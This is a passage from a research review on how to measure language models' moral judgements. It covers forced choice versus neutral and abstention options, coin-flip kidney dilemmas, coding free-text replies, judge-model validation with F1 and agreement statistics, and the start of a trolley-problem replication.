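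A standard formula shows how much noise this explanation requires:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two rankings, the share of the variation in each that is not noise. The formula is only approximate for ranks. The first two rows both used forced dilemmas, so r₂ stays the same. For the correlation to rise from 0.2 to 0.7, r₁ would have to be about 12 times as high. An increase that large is hard to attribute to noise, given that each pair of values came up in ten questions.

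The baseline reproduces an earlier protocol by Chiu and colleagues, which asks, for example, which value is "more important to uphold". The expanded version uses newly written questions about which value should take priority in a conflict. Some of the improvement may also come from this new wording, which is closer to what happens in a dilemma.

The collapse in the third row has a simpler cause. If a model answers "depends" to nearly every dilemma, too few wins and losses remain to make the second ranking reliable. Noise alone would pull the correlation towards zero, and some models would fall slightly below it by chance. A clearly negative value could also arise because the remaining dilemmas are unusual. For example, a model that chooses only when lives are at stake would produce a ranking based on emergencies.

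The collapse doesn't settle the survey dispute, because it would occur whether models chose "depends" out of habit or had no general order of values and judged each case separately. "It depends" is often a sensible answer to whether privacy or truthfulness matters more in general, but it is harder to defend once a dilemma gives the details.

Another experiment in the paper gives a reason not to treat the improved abstract ranking as the model's true set of priorities. Before presenting the dilemmas, the researchers gave each model its own ranking and told it to follow that order. This often made the model's choices match the ranking less well, and it did so consistently for the Claude models.

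### What happens when neutral answers are excluded

*Mind the Gap* cites Krosnick's 1991 paper on satisficing to support excluding neutral answers from both rankings. Satisficing is a reason to leave out the neutral option, but it doesn't justify offering the option and then dropping the answers of everyone who takes it.

Excluding these answers also leaves different values with different opponents. Suppose a model decides only three comparisons involving truthfulness, all against creativity, and picks truthfulness each time, giving it a win rate of 100 per cent. Care wins 12 of 15 comparisons against a mix of strong and weak opponents, so it ranks lower, at 80 per cent. The ranking therefore depends on which comparisons the model decided as well as on what it values.

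The comparison of correlations also leaves out models that gave more than 99 per cent neutral answers. Some cut-off is necessary, but this one keeps models that made very few choices. A model that was neutral 99 per cent of the time would have decided only 12 of the 1,200 abstract comparisons, from which the researcher would have to rank 16 values, and 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas. A near-zero correlation based on so few answers is very weak evidence that a model acts against its stated values.

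These exclusions would be more serious in a study of agreement between models. Two models that always answer "equal preference" agree completely, yet both would be excluded from the results. Dropping these answers can also hide real disagreement, because a model that answers "equal preference" disagrees with one that has a strict preference. The researchers conclude that future work should include neutral answers in the analysis.

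### GPT-4o and the value of lives

Adding a neutral option can reverse a study's conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o questions that forced it to choose between saving people in one country and people in another, and reported that it values human lives differently depending on the country. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries using a four-point scale, which required GPT-4o to favour one side, and a five-point scale, which added "no preference" in the middle.

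On the four-point scale, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, much as in the original study. On the five-point scale, it chose "no preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score. Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences result largely from the question format and that researchers shouldn't present them as deeply held biases.

That is a fair warning about the original claim, but the neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o has no leaning. Khan and colleagues presented each pair of countries in both orders and averaged the results, so a simple preference for the first or last country should mostly have cancelled out. The model may treat lives as equal when it has a neutral option and still favour certain countries when forced to choose. That would matter if someone used the model for a task with no neutral outcome. The experiment covered only one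 model, which is now old.

People show a similar pattern. *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) asked online participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. When forced to choose between a patient who had three drinks a week and an otherwise identical patient who had four, participants overwhelmingly favoured the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most did, apparently because they didn't think one extra drink a week should decide who gets the kidney.

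The pilot study by McElfresh and colleagues shows why a researcher can't simply convert abstentions into votes. It had 15 questions, with 62 participants who could flip a coin and 60 who could not. In the table, the "majority patient" is the one who received more votes on a given question.

| Group | Majority patient | Minority patient | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip offered | 581 | 74 | 275 |
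| Forced choice | 751 | 149 | – |

In the forced group, 83 per cent of votes went to the majority patient. Dropping the coin flips from the other group gives 89 per cent, while counting each flip as half a vote for either patient gives 77 per cent. Both differences from the forced result are statistically significant. If the two groups held the same views, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have become votes for the majority patient under forced choice, so the people who flipped also favoured that patient, but by a smaller margin than those who chose.

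### Models that rarely flip the coin

*Who Gets the Kidney?* put 14 of these questions to language models. The questions described each patient's age, drinking habits and number of dependent children. In nine of the 14, the patients differed in only one of these respects. Each model answered the whole series 60 times, and for each question it could choose either patient or flip a coin.

The models hardly ever chose the coin. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the others but still far less than people did, who flipped it at broadly similar rates across the questions. The researchers then replaced it with four other options, one at a time:

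- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

Models rarely chose any of these either. The wording made some difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it didn't bring the models close to the human rate.

Access to earlier answers and the temperature setting both affected how often some models chose to flip a coin. In the main experiment, each model could see its earlier answers, as a person taking a survey would remember them. Without this history, three models chose the coin slightly more often. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, always chose it on two questions where the patients differed only in how much they drank. Raising the temperature to 2, which makes the output much more random, led GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to choose the coin almost every time. But they also produced a lot of gibberish,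 and the researchers repeated each request until they got a clear decision, so these coin flips are weak evidence of moral doubt.

The study also tried to teach models when to abstain. The researchers fine-tuned four open models, training them further on 3,960 decisions by 132 people who could flip a coin instead of choosing. None of the models had chosen the coin before, but afterwards all four did so in a substantial share of their replies. They also became better at predicting human decisions, improving in the best case from 45 to 66 per cent.

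However, more than 60 per cent of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. If people flipped in about 30 per cent of cases, as in the pilot by McElfresh and colleagues, about 70 per cent of a model's flips would be wrong if it placed them at random. The fine-tuned models may therefore have learned how often people abstain but not much about which cases they abstain in.

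This failure comes partly from the task, because the examples described the patients but not the person deciding, and people can disagree about the same pair. No model could predict every individual's coin flips from that information. A decision tree, a simple statistical method, reached 64 per cent accuracy on the same pooled data. In a separate test, trees fitted to each person reached 71 per cent, which suggests that much of the variation is between people. Matching the overall rate of abstention is easier, but a model that does so may still abstain on different dilemmas from the ones people find hard.

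### When the middle option is an action

An extra option can also be a course of action. In the pilot of *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, every model chose the balanced option. The main study used binary questions instead, and its 24 models differed widely. Mistral Nemo chose the generous option 48 per cent of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85 per cent.

To discourage hedging, the new questions removed the balanced option, told the model that it was advising a friend, and allowed only a single letter as a reply. As the paper acknowledges, the role-play changes what the test measures, because recommending generosity to someone else isn't the same as being generous. The spread between models therefore can't be attributed to the missing balanced option alone.

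Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied the opposite change by adding two actions to each of 307 two-option dilemmas. The first was a compromise that keeps something important from both sides. The second reframed the problem, for example by bringing in a new principle or someone the original options had ignored. In the hospital dilemma, a compromise might be to treat only what is immediately life-threatening, and a reframed action might be to find out why the patient refuses and involve someone she trusts.

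Fifteen models and a group of human participants judged the dilemmas. How often they chose one of the new actions depended on who had written it:

| Who chose | New actions written by people | New actions written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 45.1% | 90.2% |
| Average of all 15 models | 41.0% | 82.0% |

Models may prefer text written in the style of a language model, or GPT-5 may have written better alternatives. Separate evaluators tended to prefer model-written alternatives to human-written ones, although the human participants chose both kinds about equally often. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, because people and GPT-5 wrote alternatives for different dilemmas. Choi and colleagues also warn that their prompt stressed feasibility and resolving conflict, which may have encouraged models to compromise.

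A popular compromise can increase agreement between models without changing their views on the original conflict. If two models disagree about whether to override the patient's refusal but both accept partial treatment, they match in the four-option version. They do endorse the same action, but in response to a different question from the binary one.

Choi and colleagues report that models agree with people more closely when people choose one of the new actions. When the human majority chose a new action, models also chose one of the two new actions in 65 to 69 per cent of cases. When the majority chose an original option, models chose one of the original options in 50 per cent. But models chose new actions in about 60 per cent of all dilemmas, so choosing them at that rate regardless of the dilemma would give scores of about 60 and 40 per cent. The improvement over this baseline is no larger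 for the new actions than for the original options.

### Why abstention rates differ so much

The studies give rates from close to zero to 100 per cent, although not all of the options are abstentions.

| Task | Extra option | How often models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Rank two values in general | Equal preference, or depends/cannot decide | 48.2–100%, depending on the model |
| Compare lives in two countries | No preference | 100% (GPT-4o only) |
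| Choose between selfishness and generosity | A balanced action | 100% |
| Choose between two actions in a dilemma | A compromise or reframed action | 41% or 82%, depending on the writer |
| Give a kidney to one of two patients | Flip a coin, or one of four other wordings | Rarely |

Differences between model families explain some of the variation. In the dilemmas of *Mind the Gap*, Llama models mostly chose an action and some Mistral models almost never did. But two models abstained often in one study and rarely or never in another, so neither has a fixed tendency to abstain. GPT-4o always chose "no preference" between lives in different countries, yet seldom flipped a coin between two patients. Gemma-3-4B chose "equal preference" about 70 per cent of the time in *Mind the Gap*, but never chose the coin in the kidney study before fine-tuning.

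The amount of detail in the question is a more promising explanation. Without more facts, there is little reason to rank privacy above truthfulness or a life in one country above a life in another. The kidney questions included facts the models could use as reasons, such as age or drinking, and often only one fact favoured either patient. But detail doesn't always lead to a decision. Some models stayed neutral on almost all of the 3,000 dilemmas, which are concrete and much longer than the kidney questions.

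The wording probably matters too. "It depends" is easy to accept because it is true of most moral conflicts and commits the model to nothing, whereas flipping a coin leaves someone's life to chance, and "Both patients are too similar" makes a claim that the description may contradict. Wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since "I need more information" was also unpopular in the kidney study, but that study never offered a general "it depends". Nobody has shown how the same models would respond to the same dilemmas with each of these options, so the relative importance of wording and detail is uncertain.

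Finally, a compromise can be attractive in itself. Choi and colleagues took about half of their dilemmas from the set used in *Mind the Gap*, where many models chose "equal" or "depends". Some of those answers may have meant that an obvious compromise was better than either action. Offering the compromise and "it depends" as separate options would test this.

### Choosing and wording the options

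A study that compares moral views should offer at least one way to abstain, unless the system under test will face a forced choice in use, as a content filter does. A single general option works poorly because it combines replies that mean different things. *Mind the Gap* puts "it depends" and "cannot decide" together, although the first may be a conditional verdict and the second expresses uncertainty. In the dilemmas, its "equal" option covers actions that are "equally valid/invalid", so it combines the view that both are permissible with the view that both are wrong. Two models that choose this option for opposite reasons would count as agreeing. Similarly, "no preference" between lives might express indifference or an objection to ranking them.

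The following wordings keep the main possibilities apart. They are suggestions, and no study has tested them as a set.

| What the model may mean | Possible wording | How to record it |
|---|---|---|
| Both are allowed | "Both actions are permissible, and neither is required." | Verdict |
| Both are wrong | "Both actions are wrong." | Verdict |
| Indifference | "Neither action is morally better than the other." | Verdict on how the actions compare |
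| Uncertainty | "One action may be better, but I can't tell which." | Abstention |
| Missing information | "The answer depends on this missing fact: ..." | Conditional verdict if the reply judges each case; otherwise non-answer |
| Objection to the question | "No one should decide between these options on this basis." | Abstention, counted separately |
| Another course of action | "I would do this instead: ..." | A separate action |

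"Both are permissible" and "neither is better" need to be separate options because someone can think one action is better without thinking it is required. For example, giving away a month's salary may be better than keeping it, even though both are permissible. The researcher also needs to know whether a model has expressed indifference or uncertainty. Whether either justifies withholding a verdict is a separate, philosophical question.

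If all nine options were in one list, a model could favour one because of its position, and the seven additions would far outnumber the two original actions. A two-step design avoids these problems. The first question offers the two actions and "neither of these answers", in an order randomised separately for each model. If the model chooses "neither", a follow-up question asks why and lists the possible reasons. The model may still pick a reason that had nothing to do with its first answer, so the follow-up needs checking against cases where the right reason is known.

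Such cases are easy to construct. If two patients are identical, the expected reason for abstaining is indifference. If the text leaves out whether a patient is lucid, the model should ask for that fact and stop asking once the researcher adds it. If one patient is better off on every relevant point, a model that still abstains probably does so out of habit or because it objects to the comparison.

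The researcher can also vary how much the options differ. McElfresh and colleagues describe people who abstain because two options are too close with a simple formula:

P(coin) = e^λ / (e^d + e^(−d) + e^λ)

Here d is the difference in value between the two patients and λ is the person's readiness to flip a coin. With λ set to 1, the probability of a flip is 58 per cent when the patients are equally deserving, 27 per cent when d is 2, and 5 per cent when d is 4. If a model's abstentions come from indifference, they should become rarer similarly as d grows. If the abstention rate stays the same whatever the value of d, something else is causing the abstentions.

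McElfresh and colleagues also wrote formulas for other reasons, such as finding both options attractive or both unattractive. They fitted these to 106 people who had flipped the coin at least once. The formula above made the best predictions for 29 of them, and the one for two attractive options did so for 22. For another 30, a small neural network predicted best, but it doesn't show why they flipped the coin. The individual classifications are rough because there were only 20 answers per person to fit each formula. Even so, a coin flip doesn't always mean that the options are equal, and a researcher shouldn't assume that it means this for a model.

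After a model abstains, a separate request without the opt-out can reveal which way it leans. That answer belongs in its own column, because counting it as a verdict would bring back the forced choice that the opt-out was meant to avoid. Omitting it would hide leanings like those GPT-4o showed between countries.

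## Letting models answer freely and coding what they say

Even a well-worded list of options may not contain a model's view. A model that answers freely can add a condition, propose another course of action or decline, but someone then has to decide whether each reply contains a verdict and, if so, which one.

A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Put the dilemma to the model without a list of answers.
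2. Write a codebook, which defines each category and gives rules for borderline replies.
3. Have at least two people code the same sample of replies independently.
4. Measure how well they agree, and settle their differences.
5. Compare any judge model with the settled human labels, one category at a time.
6. Code the remaining replies, and correct the totals for the judge's known errors.

Researchers who skip the fifth step can lose the benefit of free answers. If a judge model codes answers that give no verdict as verdicts, it makes the data look falsely complete, as forced choice does.

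### How the question affects coverage

Free-text prompts differ in how strongly they ask for a verdict. Huang asked for a decision between two courses of action. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used posts from the Reddit forum whose members judge one another's conflicts. In one condition, four models received the post without instructions.

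In Huang's experiment, nearly all replies contained a verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models 100 unaltered posts without instructions, their judge model found no verdict in 21 per cent of the replies, compared with 0.2 and 2 per cent in two formats that asked for a label. Without instructions, models also blamed only the poster in 9.2 per cent of replies, compared with 38.2 per cent in the main labelled format, and tended to offer support and practical advice.

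The two studies also use different dilemmas and models, but the difference in prompts alone would lead one to expect a gap. Researchers who want to know what users will read should add no instructions. Those who want to compare verdicts should ask for a decision and report the wording of the request alongside the coverage, because the request already puts some pressure on the model. Free-text answers are still subject to order effects, since a prompt that describes two courses of action has to put one first. Researchers should vary the order, as they would with printed options.

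### Matching different wordings to one action

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, developed an early method for reading varied answers. Their survey, MoralChoice, contains 1,367 scenarios with two possible actions each, and they gave it to 28 models. The prompts listed both actions, so this was not fully free response, but models could still express the same choice in many ways. If option A is to tell a white lie, then "A", "Option A" and "I would tell the lie" all choose it. The method therefore defines the probability of an action as a sum:

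P(action) = sum of P(wording) over all wordings that express the action

Nobody can list every wording, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated the sum by collecting several replies to each question and using fixed rules to match each reply to an action. They also asked each question in several forms and averaged the results. They put refusals and invalid answers, which matched neither action, in separate categories.

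Keeping these categories separate is useful only if the researcher also reports how many replies fall into each. Suppose a model refuses nine times out of ten and picks option A once. A probability calculated only from the replies that choose an option would be 100 per cent for A, and the model would appear certain.

Matching rules work well when a reply is short and repeats one of the listed actions. A paragraph about the hospital dilemma will usually mention both treating the patient and respecting her refusal, so searching for either phrase won't show which one the model favours.

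### Why hedging words are a poor measure

Counting words such as "perhaps" looks like a cheap way to find non-verdicts. But a hedged reply may still contain a verdict, and an unhedged one may not. Here are two invented replies to the hospital dilemma:

- "Perhaps I'm missing something, and the doctors may see it differently, but it seems wrong to override her refusal."
- "Her autonomy clearly matters, and so does her life. Ethicists definitely disagree about such cases."

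The first gives a verdict with three hedges. The second has no hedges and expresses confidence twice, but gives no verdict. Counting hedging and confident words would wrongly rate the second as more committed than the first.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva built a more careful word list than most and used it for a narrower purpose, to measure how confident the models sounded when explaining a verdict. They subtracted the number of hedges from the number of confidence words and divided the result by the length of the text. The hedges include "seems", "might", "perhaps" and "unclear", and the confidence words include "clearly" and "definitely". A match doesn't count if a word such as "not" comes shortly before it.

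The researchers considered counting "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid" as hedges, and checked 200 randomly chosen uses by hand. Two-thirds were assertions, such as "Your reaction is reasonable", and the rest followed the pattern "It's reasonable to feel upset". In a moral explanation, "reasonable" usually states a judgement instead of weakening one. None of the 200 uses was a hedge, so they left all three words out.

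The mistake would have been large compared with the effects they were studying. The excluded words occurred 0.16 to 0.43 times per 100 words, while retelling a post in the third person, which had the largest effect on tone, changed the confidence score by only 0.082 per 100 words. A modest change in how often models wrote "reasonable" could have hidden that effect or created a false one.

Even the final list would miscount hedges in some moral verdicts, because it counts "may" as a hedge and "may" can also grant permission. "The hospital may treat her, and it may let her refuse" would score two hedges, although it is a firm claim that both options are permissible.

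The same study gives direct evidence that a model can hedge often and still take a side. It examined the written reasoning that three models produced before answering. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, hedged most often, at 3.91 times per 100 words. But it also took a side early in its analysis more often than the others, in 68.4 per cent of cases, compared with 55.1 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 51.2 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A judge model identified the early commitments and agreed with human coders on 87 per cent of a sample. These texts are reasoning and not final answers, but they give a reason not to treat frequent hedging as a lack of commitment.

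### Coding a sample by hand

Elkins and Chun coded explanations of forced choices rather than free answers, but their work illustrates the procedure well because it shows how people, a simple rule and a judge model each coded the same replies.

Two trained coders independently read 198 replies and sorted each into one of five categories: supports the proposed act, opposes it, considers it permissible but not required, is uncertain or says it depends, or refuses or is invalid. They separately recorded whether the explanation matched the formal answer. An earlier batch of 51 replies was used to refine the codebook. Elkins and Chun discarded those labels and then froze the rules, so the published figures exclude the replies that shaped the categories.

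The coders chose the same stance for 81.8 per cent of the replies. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most replies fall into two categories. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The observed disagreement was 18.2 per cent. With these category sizes, random labels would disagree about 60 per cent of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.698. By Krippendorff's rule of thumb, researchers can rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.80 but can draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.78, so the true reliability could be below 0.667.

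Elkins and Chun prefer Gwet's AC1, which gives 0.786. They argue that alpha is too low when a few categories dominate. AC1 assumes much less chance agreement, about 15 per cent here instead of 40. But a study of non-answers depends on the rare categories, and neither coefficient shows how well the coders distinguished those. A separate agreement figure for the simpler question of whether a reply contains a verdict would have been more useful.

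The coders disagreed about the stance, the match with the formal answer, or both in 41 of the 198 replies. The project lead settled all 41 and recorded the reasons. This was transparent, but one person who knew the purpose of the study decided about a fifth of the final labels. It would be safer to have a third coder, who doesn't know which model wrote each reply, settle the disagreements.

By the final labels, 39 of the binary measure's 102 endorsements were false. In 25 of these the model opposed the act, in eight it was uncertain or said that it depended, in five it refused or gave an invalid answer, and in one it found the act permissible but not required. Almost all of the binary measure's errors were false endorsements, since it hardly ever missed a real one.

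The size of the error also depended on the kind of model. Agreement between the binary measure and the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.90 for the Chinese models and 0.74 for the American commercial models, but only 0.25 for the small open ones. If a small open model were compared with a commercial one, part of the apparent moral disagreement would therefore come from the coding. Researchers need to check their labels separately for each model or group of models, because the labels can be accurate on average but nearly useless for one of them.

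### How a judge can be 81 per cent accurate and still fail

Elkins and Chun also tested whether a judge model could replace the human coders. They set the passing mark in advance at a macro-F1 of 0.70. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, matched the final human stance label in 81.3 per cent of cases, but its macro-F1 was only 0.351.

F1 measures how well a judge handles a single category. It combines precision, the share of the judge's labels in that category that are correct, with recall, the share of the category's true members that the judge finds:

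F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A category's F1 score is 1 if the judge finds every reply that belongs in the category and adds none that don't, and 0 if it identifies none correctly. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of these scores, so a category with ten replies counts as much as one with a hundred.

| Stance towards the act | Replies, by human label | Judge's F1 |
|---|---|---|
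| Opposes | 110 | 0.877 |
| Supports | 64 | 0.878 |
| Uncertain or depends | 12 | 0 |
| Refusal or invalid | 11 | 0 |
| Permissible but not required | 1 | 0 |

The first two scores are published. The others must be zero, because the first two alone account for the average: (0.877 + 0.878) / 5 = 0.351. The judge never used the two abstention categories.

Accuracy did not show this because it gives every reply the same weight. Of the 198 replies, 174 supported or opposed the act, so a judge that used only these two categories could reach 88 per cent. GPT-4o-mini coded 161 replies correctly and 37 incorrectly, including all 24 in the three small categories. Its accuracy was almost the same as the 81.8 per cent agreement between the two human coders, so a researcher who looked only at these totals might have concluded that the judge was as good as a person.

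Macro-F1 weights every category equally, however few replies it contains. The "permissible" category contains only one, so a judge that missed it would lose about a fifth of its score even if it got everything else right. GPT-4o-mini still scores poorly without that category, averaging 0.44 over the other four. Measuring how well a judge recognises a rare category requires more examples of it. With 23 abstentions in the sample, a judge that recognised one in ten would miss all of them about 9 per cent of the time.

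A newer judge, GPT-5-mini, did no better with the same prompt and sorted every reply into "supports" or "opposes". If a researcher had used either judge to code the full experiment, coverage would have looked nearly complete even for models that sometimes declined to answer.

### Two judges that agree on 99.3 per cent of replies

Huang's results look much better. The models' replies named no letter or label. Two judge models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, recorded which course of action each reply chose, or that it made no clear commitment, with a separate code for refusals. The judges found a commitment in 97.5 per cent of the replies and agreed on 99.3 per cent of those that both had scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply committed at all, and in the 22,471 replies where both judges found a commitment, they agreed on which course of action it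 chose.

Huang also swapped the order of the judge's options, which changed none of 2,257 verdicts, and replaced the option labels with neutral ones, which changed none of 1,123. The median correlation between the coded verdicts and the acceptability ratings that the same models had given separately was 0.87. This supports the view that the judges were recording real stances and not inventing them.

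The agreement figure is weaker evidence of how well the judges agree on non-verdicts, because non-verdicts are so rare. The 159 disagreements make up 0.7 per cent of the jointly scored replies, which therefore number about 22,700. Subtracting the 22,471 joint commitments and the disagreements leaves roughly 80 replies in which both judges found no commitment, or at most about 250 if the percentage was rounded. The judges therefore agreed on no more than about 61 per cent of the replies that at least one of them considered uncommitted.

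A human check gave a similar result. Huang coded 120 cases, mostly difficult ones, without seeing the judges' labels. Huang agreed with one judge in 87.9 per cent of cases, and with the other in 78.3 per cent, about whether the reply committed. When Huang and a judge both saw a commitment, they disagreed about its direction only once, and on a second reading Huang found no commitment in that reply. This was one person's reading of a deliberately hard sample, so the percentages don't apply to the whole experiment.

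### Why the two studies differ

The two results seem to conflict, but the studies differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Elkins and Chun | Huang |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 16, including four small open models | Ten recent models from three companies |
| What the judge read | "Agree" or "disagree", with an explanation | A decision in the model's own words |
| Categories | Five stances | Two courses of action, no clear commitment, refusal |
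| Replies without a clear choice for or against | 12% of the coded sample | About 2.5% |
| Judge models | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini | One Claude and one GPT model |
| Standard of comparison | Human labels | The other judge, with a human check of 120 cases |
| Main result | 81.3% accuracy, macro-F1 of 0.351 | 99.3% agreement |

The 81.3 per cent figure measures a judge's agreement with people, while the 99.3 per cent is between two judges. Two judges could agree perfectly even if both mistook every non-verdict for a verdict. Huang's judges did use the "no clear commitment" category, so they did not fail in the way GPT-4o-mini did, but we can't tell from their agreement alone how many non-verdicts they both missed.

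Huang's replies were probably easier to code. A judge that reads "disagree" in response to "he should not rob the store" has to interpret a double negative, and the explanation may contradict the answer. The human coders found such a contradiction in 26 of the 198 replies, 21 of them from the small open models. Huang asked larger models for a decision, so the judges only had to record the course of action stated in each reply, without having to separate "permissible" from "uncertain".

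The models, judges and categories all differed between the two studies, so the comparison doesn't show that free text is easier to code than explained forced choices. It also doesn't show that better judge models have solved the problem, since the newer of the two judges Elkins and Chun tested did worse. To separate the causes, someone could have Huang's judges code the 198 hand-coded replies using Huang's instructions. Both studies suggest that judges are much better at telling which side a reply takes than at telling whether it takes a side at all.

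A judge can also make the opposite mistake and code a verdict as an abstention. To validate the coding of their free-text replies, van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared GPT-4.1-mini with two people on 59 replies, chosen to include many ambiguous ones. The judge coded 40 per cent of them as "no verdict", compared with 15 to 19 per cent for the people. It probably miscoded hedged verdicts and advice that implied a judgement. It agreed with one person on only 47.5 per cent of the replies and with the other on 55.9 per cent, but the two people agreed with each other on only 67.8 per cent.

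The figure of 21 per cent for free replies without a verdict is therefore probably too high. But the paper names Gemini as the judge in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another, so the validation may not cover the judge that produced the figure. Coding errors must also explain some of the 55 per cent of cases in which verdicts from free text differed from those in the main labelled format.

The shift towards leniency is better supported. When the researchers reduced the categories to whether the reply blamed the poster, the judge agreed well with people, with a kappa between 0.79 and 0.90. The verdict on blame changed between formats in 875 cases, and in 775 of them it went from blaming the poster to not blaming them. Random coding errors would be unlikely to produce such a lopsided result.

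### Coding the remaining replies

If one judge invents verdicts and another overlooks them, researchers can't apply a standard correction. They have to measure the error in their own data. One simple estimate combines the judge's labels for all replies with the human labels for a random sample:

corrected share = judge's share in all replies + (human share − judge's share in the sample)

Suppose a judge finds non-verdicts in 5 per cent of a model's 10,000 replies. In a random sample of 300 of those replies, people find them in 9 per cent and the judge finds them in 6 per cent. The corrected estimate is 5 + (9 − 6) = 8 per cent. This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, a method that also gives valid confidence intervals. Elkins and Chun recommend it for extending their human labels to the full experiment but leave the calculation to future work.

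The researcher has to repeat the correction for each model, because a judge may label replies in one model's style more accurately than replies in another's. The same formula works for pairwise agreement if the hand-coded sample contains both models' replies to the same dilemmas. For example, suppose the two models agree on 80 per cent of all the dilemmas according to the judge's labels. If they agree on 78 per cent of the sample according to the judge and 70 per cent according to the human coders, the corrected figure is 72 per cent. Hand-coding 300 replies from each model, but to different dilemmas, would give two good coverage estimates but no way to correct the agreement between the models.

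The correction fixes the totals but not the individual labels. To improve the labels, researchers can use two judges from different companies and have a person read every reply that either judge labels uncommitted. In Huang's experiment, the person would have read at most about 400 of the roughly 22,700 jointly scored replies. This would miss non-verdicts that both judges labelled as verdicts, so the person should also read a random sample of the replies on which the judges agree. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate among all such replies is probably below 1 per cent.

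A random sample contains few examples of rare categories. If 2 per cent of replies are non-verdicts, a sample of 200 will contain about four, which is too few to test a judge. The researcher can add replies that look doubtful, such as those on which the judges disagree, but must give these less weight when estimating overall rates. Otherwise non-verdicts will look more common than they are.

### A short codebook

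Coders should not know which model wrote a reply. They can tell a verdict from a non-verdict by which answers the reply rules out. The rules below are suggestions that draw on the studies above. They use the hospital dilemma and cover the cases coders are most likely to disagree on.

| Borderline reply | Code |
|---|---|
| "I can't give medical advice, but overriding her refusal would be wrong." | Verdict: do not override. Note the refusal language. |
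| "I can't decide this for you. Her autonomy matters, and so does her life." | Non-verdict |
| "My first thought was to treat her. On reflection, she has the right to refuse." | Verdict: do not override, because the last stated judgement counts |
| "The hospital should treat her. Treating her against her will would be wrong." | Non-verdict, marked as contradictory |
| (Required label: "agree" with overriding.) "Nobody may treat her without consent." | Record the label and the stance of the explanation in separate columns |
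| "If she is lucid, respect her choice. If she is delirious, treat her." | A verdict on each case. If the dilemma says which case applies, record only that verdict. |
| "It depends on your values." | Non-verdict |
| "I lean towards respecting her refusal." | Verdict: do not override, with a hedge |
| "Neither choice would be wrong." | Verdict: both permissible |
| "Both sides have a point." | Non-verdict |
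| "It's understandable that the doctors want to treat her." | Non-verdict, unless the reply also judges the act |
| "Most ethicists would respect her refusal." | Non-verdict, unless the reply endorses their view |

Under the first rule, the researcher again codes a reply by the answer it gives, even if the reply also says it won't answer. Noting the refusal language makes it possible to check later whether replies with such disclaimers differ from the others.

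Contradictory replies need more than one rule because they have different causes. When a reply reverses an earlier judgement, the final judgement is the best record of the model's position. When a free answer asserts both sides and withdraws neither, a coder has no good reason to prefer either statement. When a required label conflicts with its explanation, the model may have misread the question, as the small models in Elkins and Chun's experiment may have done with "should not". Their coders recorded the stance towards the act in one column and the conflict in another. With both columns, a researcher can calculate agreement from the labels and again from the explanations, and report the difference.

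Elkins and Chun's category "uncertain or depends" groups undecided replies with conditional replies that give a clear verdict for each of two cases, so it loses the conditional verdicts. The rule above keeps them.

The distinction between "both permissible" and a non-verdict probably needs the most examples. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's human coders disagreed most often on this distinction, where one coder saw a judgement that nobody was at fault and the other saw only advice, and on whether a reply blamed the poster alone or everyone. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave their judge a useful rule for sympathetic replies, which is to classify what the reply says about the actions, even if it also acknowledges feelings.

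Before the main coding begins, two people should try the rules on about 50 replies, discuss each disagreement and rewrite any rule they read differently. Researchers should then give the judge model the same final rules, including the examples and an explicit "no verdict" category. If its instructions define the categories differently from the human codebook, researchers cannot tell whether low agreement with the human coders means the judge misread the replies or followed different rules.

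## Why a model declines and when it stops declining

Coding shows that a model gave no verdict, but not why. Suppose one model says that the hospital should respect the patient's refusal, and another declines to answer. If asked differently, the second model might give the same verdict or the opposite one. Its developer may have trained it to avoid medical questions, or a filter may have blocked the request. A single reply rarely reveals the cause, but researchers can change one feature of the request at a time, see whether the model starts to answer, and compare the verdicts it then gives.

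### The trolley replication

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarianism, the view that an act's overall consequences determine whether it is right, favours sacrificing one person in both cases. Many people think it is acceptable to pull the lever but not to push the person.

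In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) put the trolley and footbridge dilemmas to GPT-4o and to o1-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem before replying. They began the trolley prompt with "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no and the number of deaths. In the trolley dilemma, 99.2 per cent of o1-mini's replies were yes, compared with 41.5 per cent of GPT-4o's. In the footbridge dilemma, the figures were 40.1 per cent and zero. They called o1-mini "decisively more utilitarian" and asked whether smarter models are more susceptible to utilitarian arithmetic.

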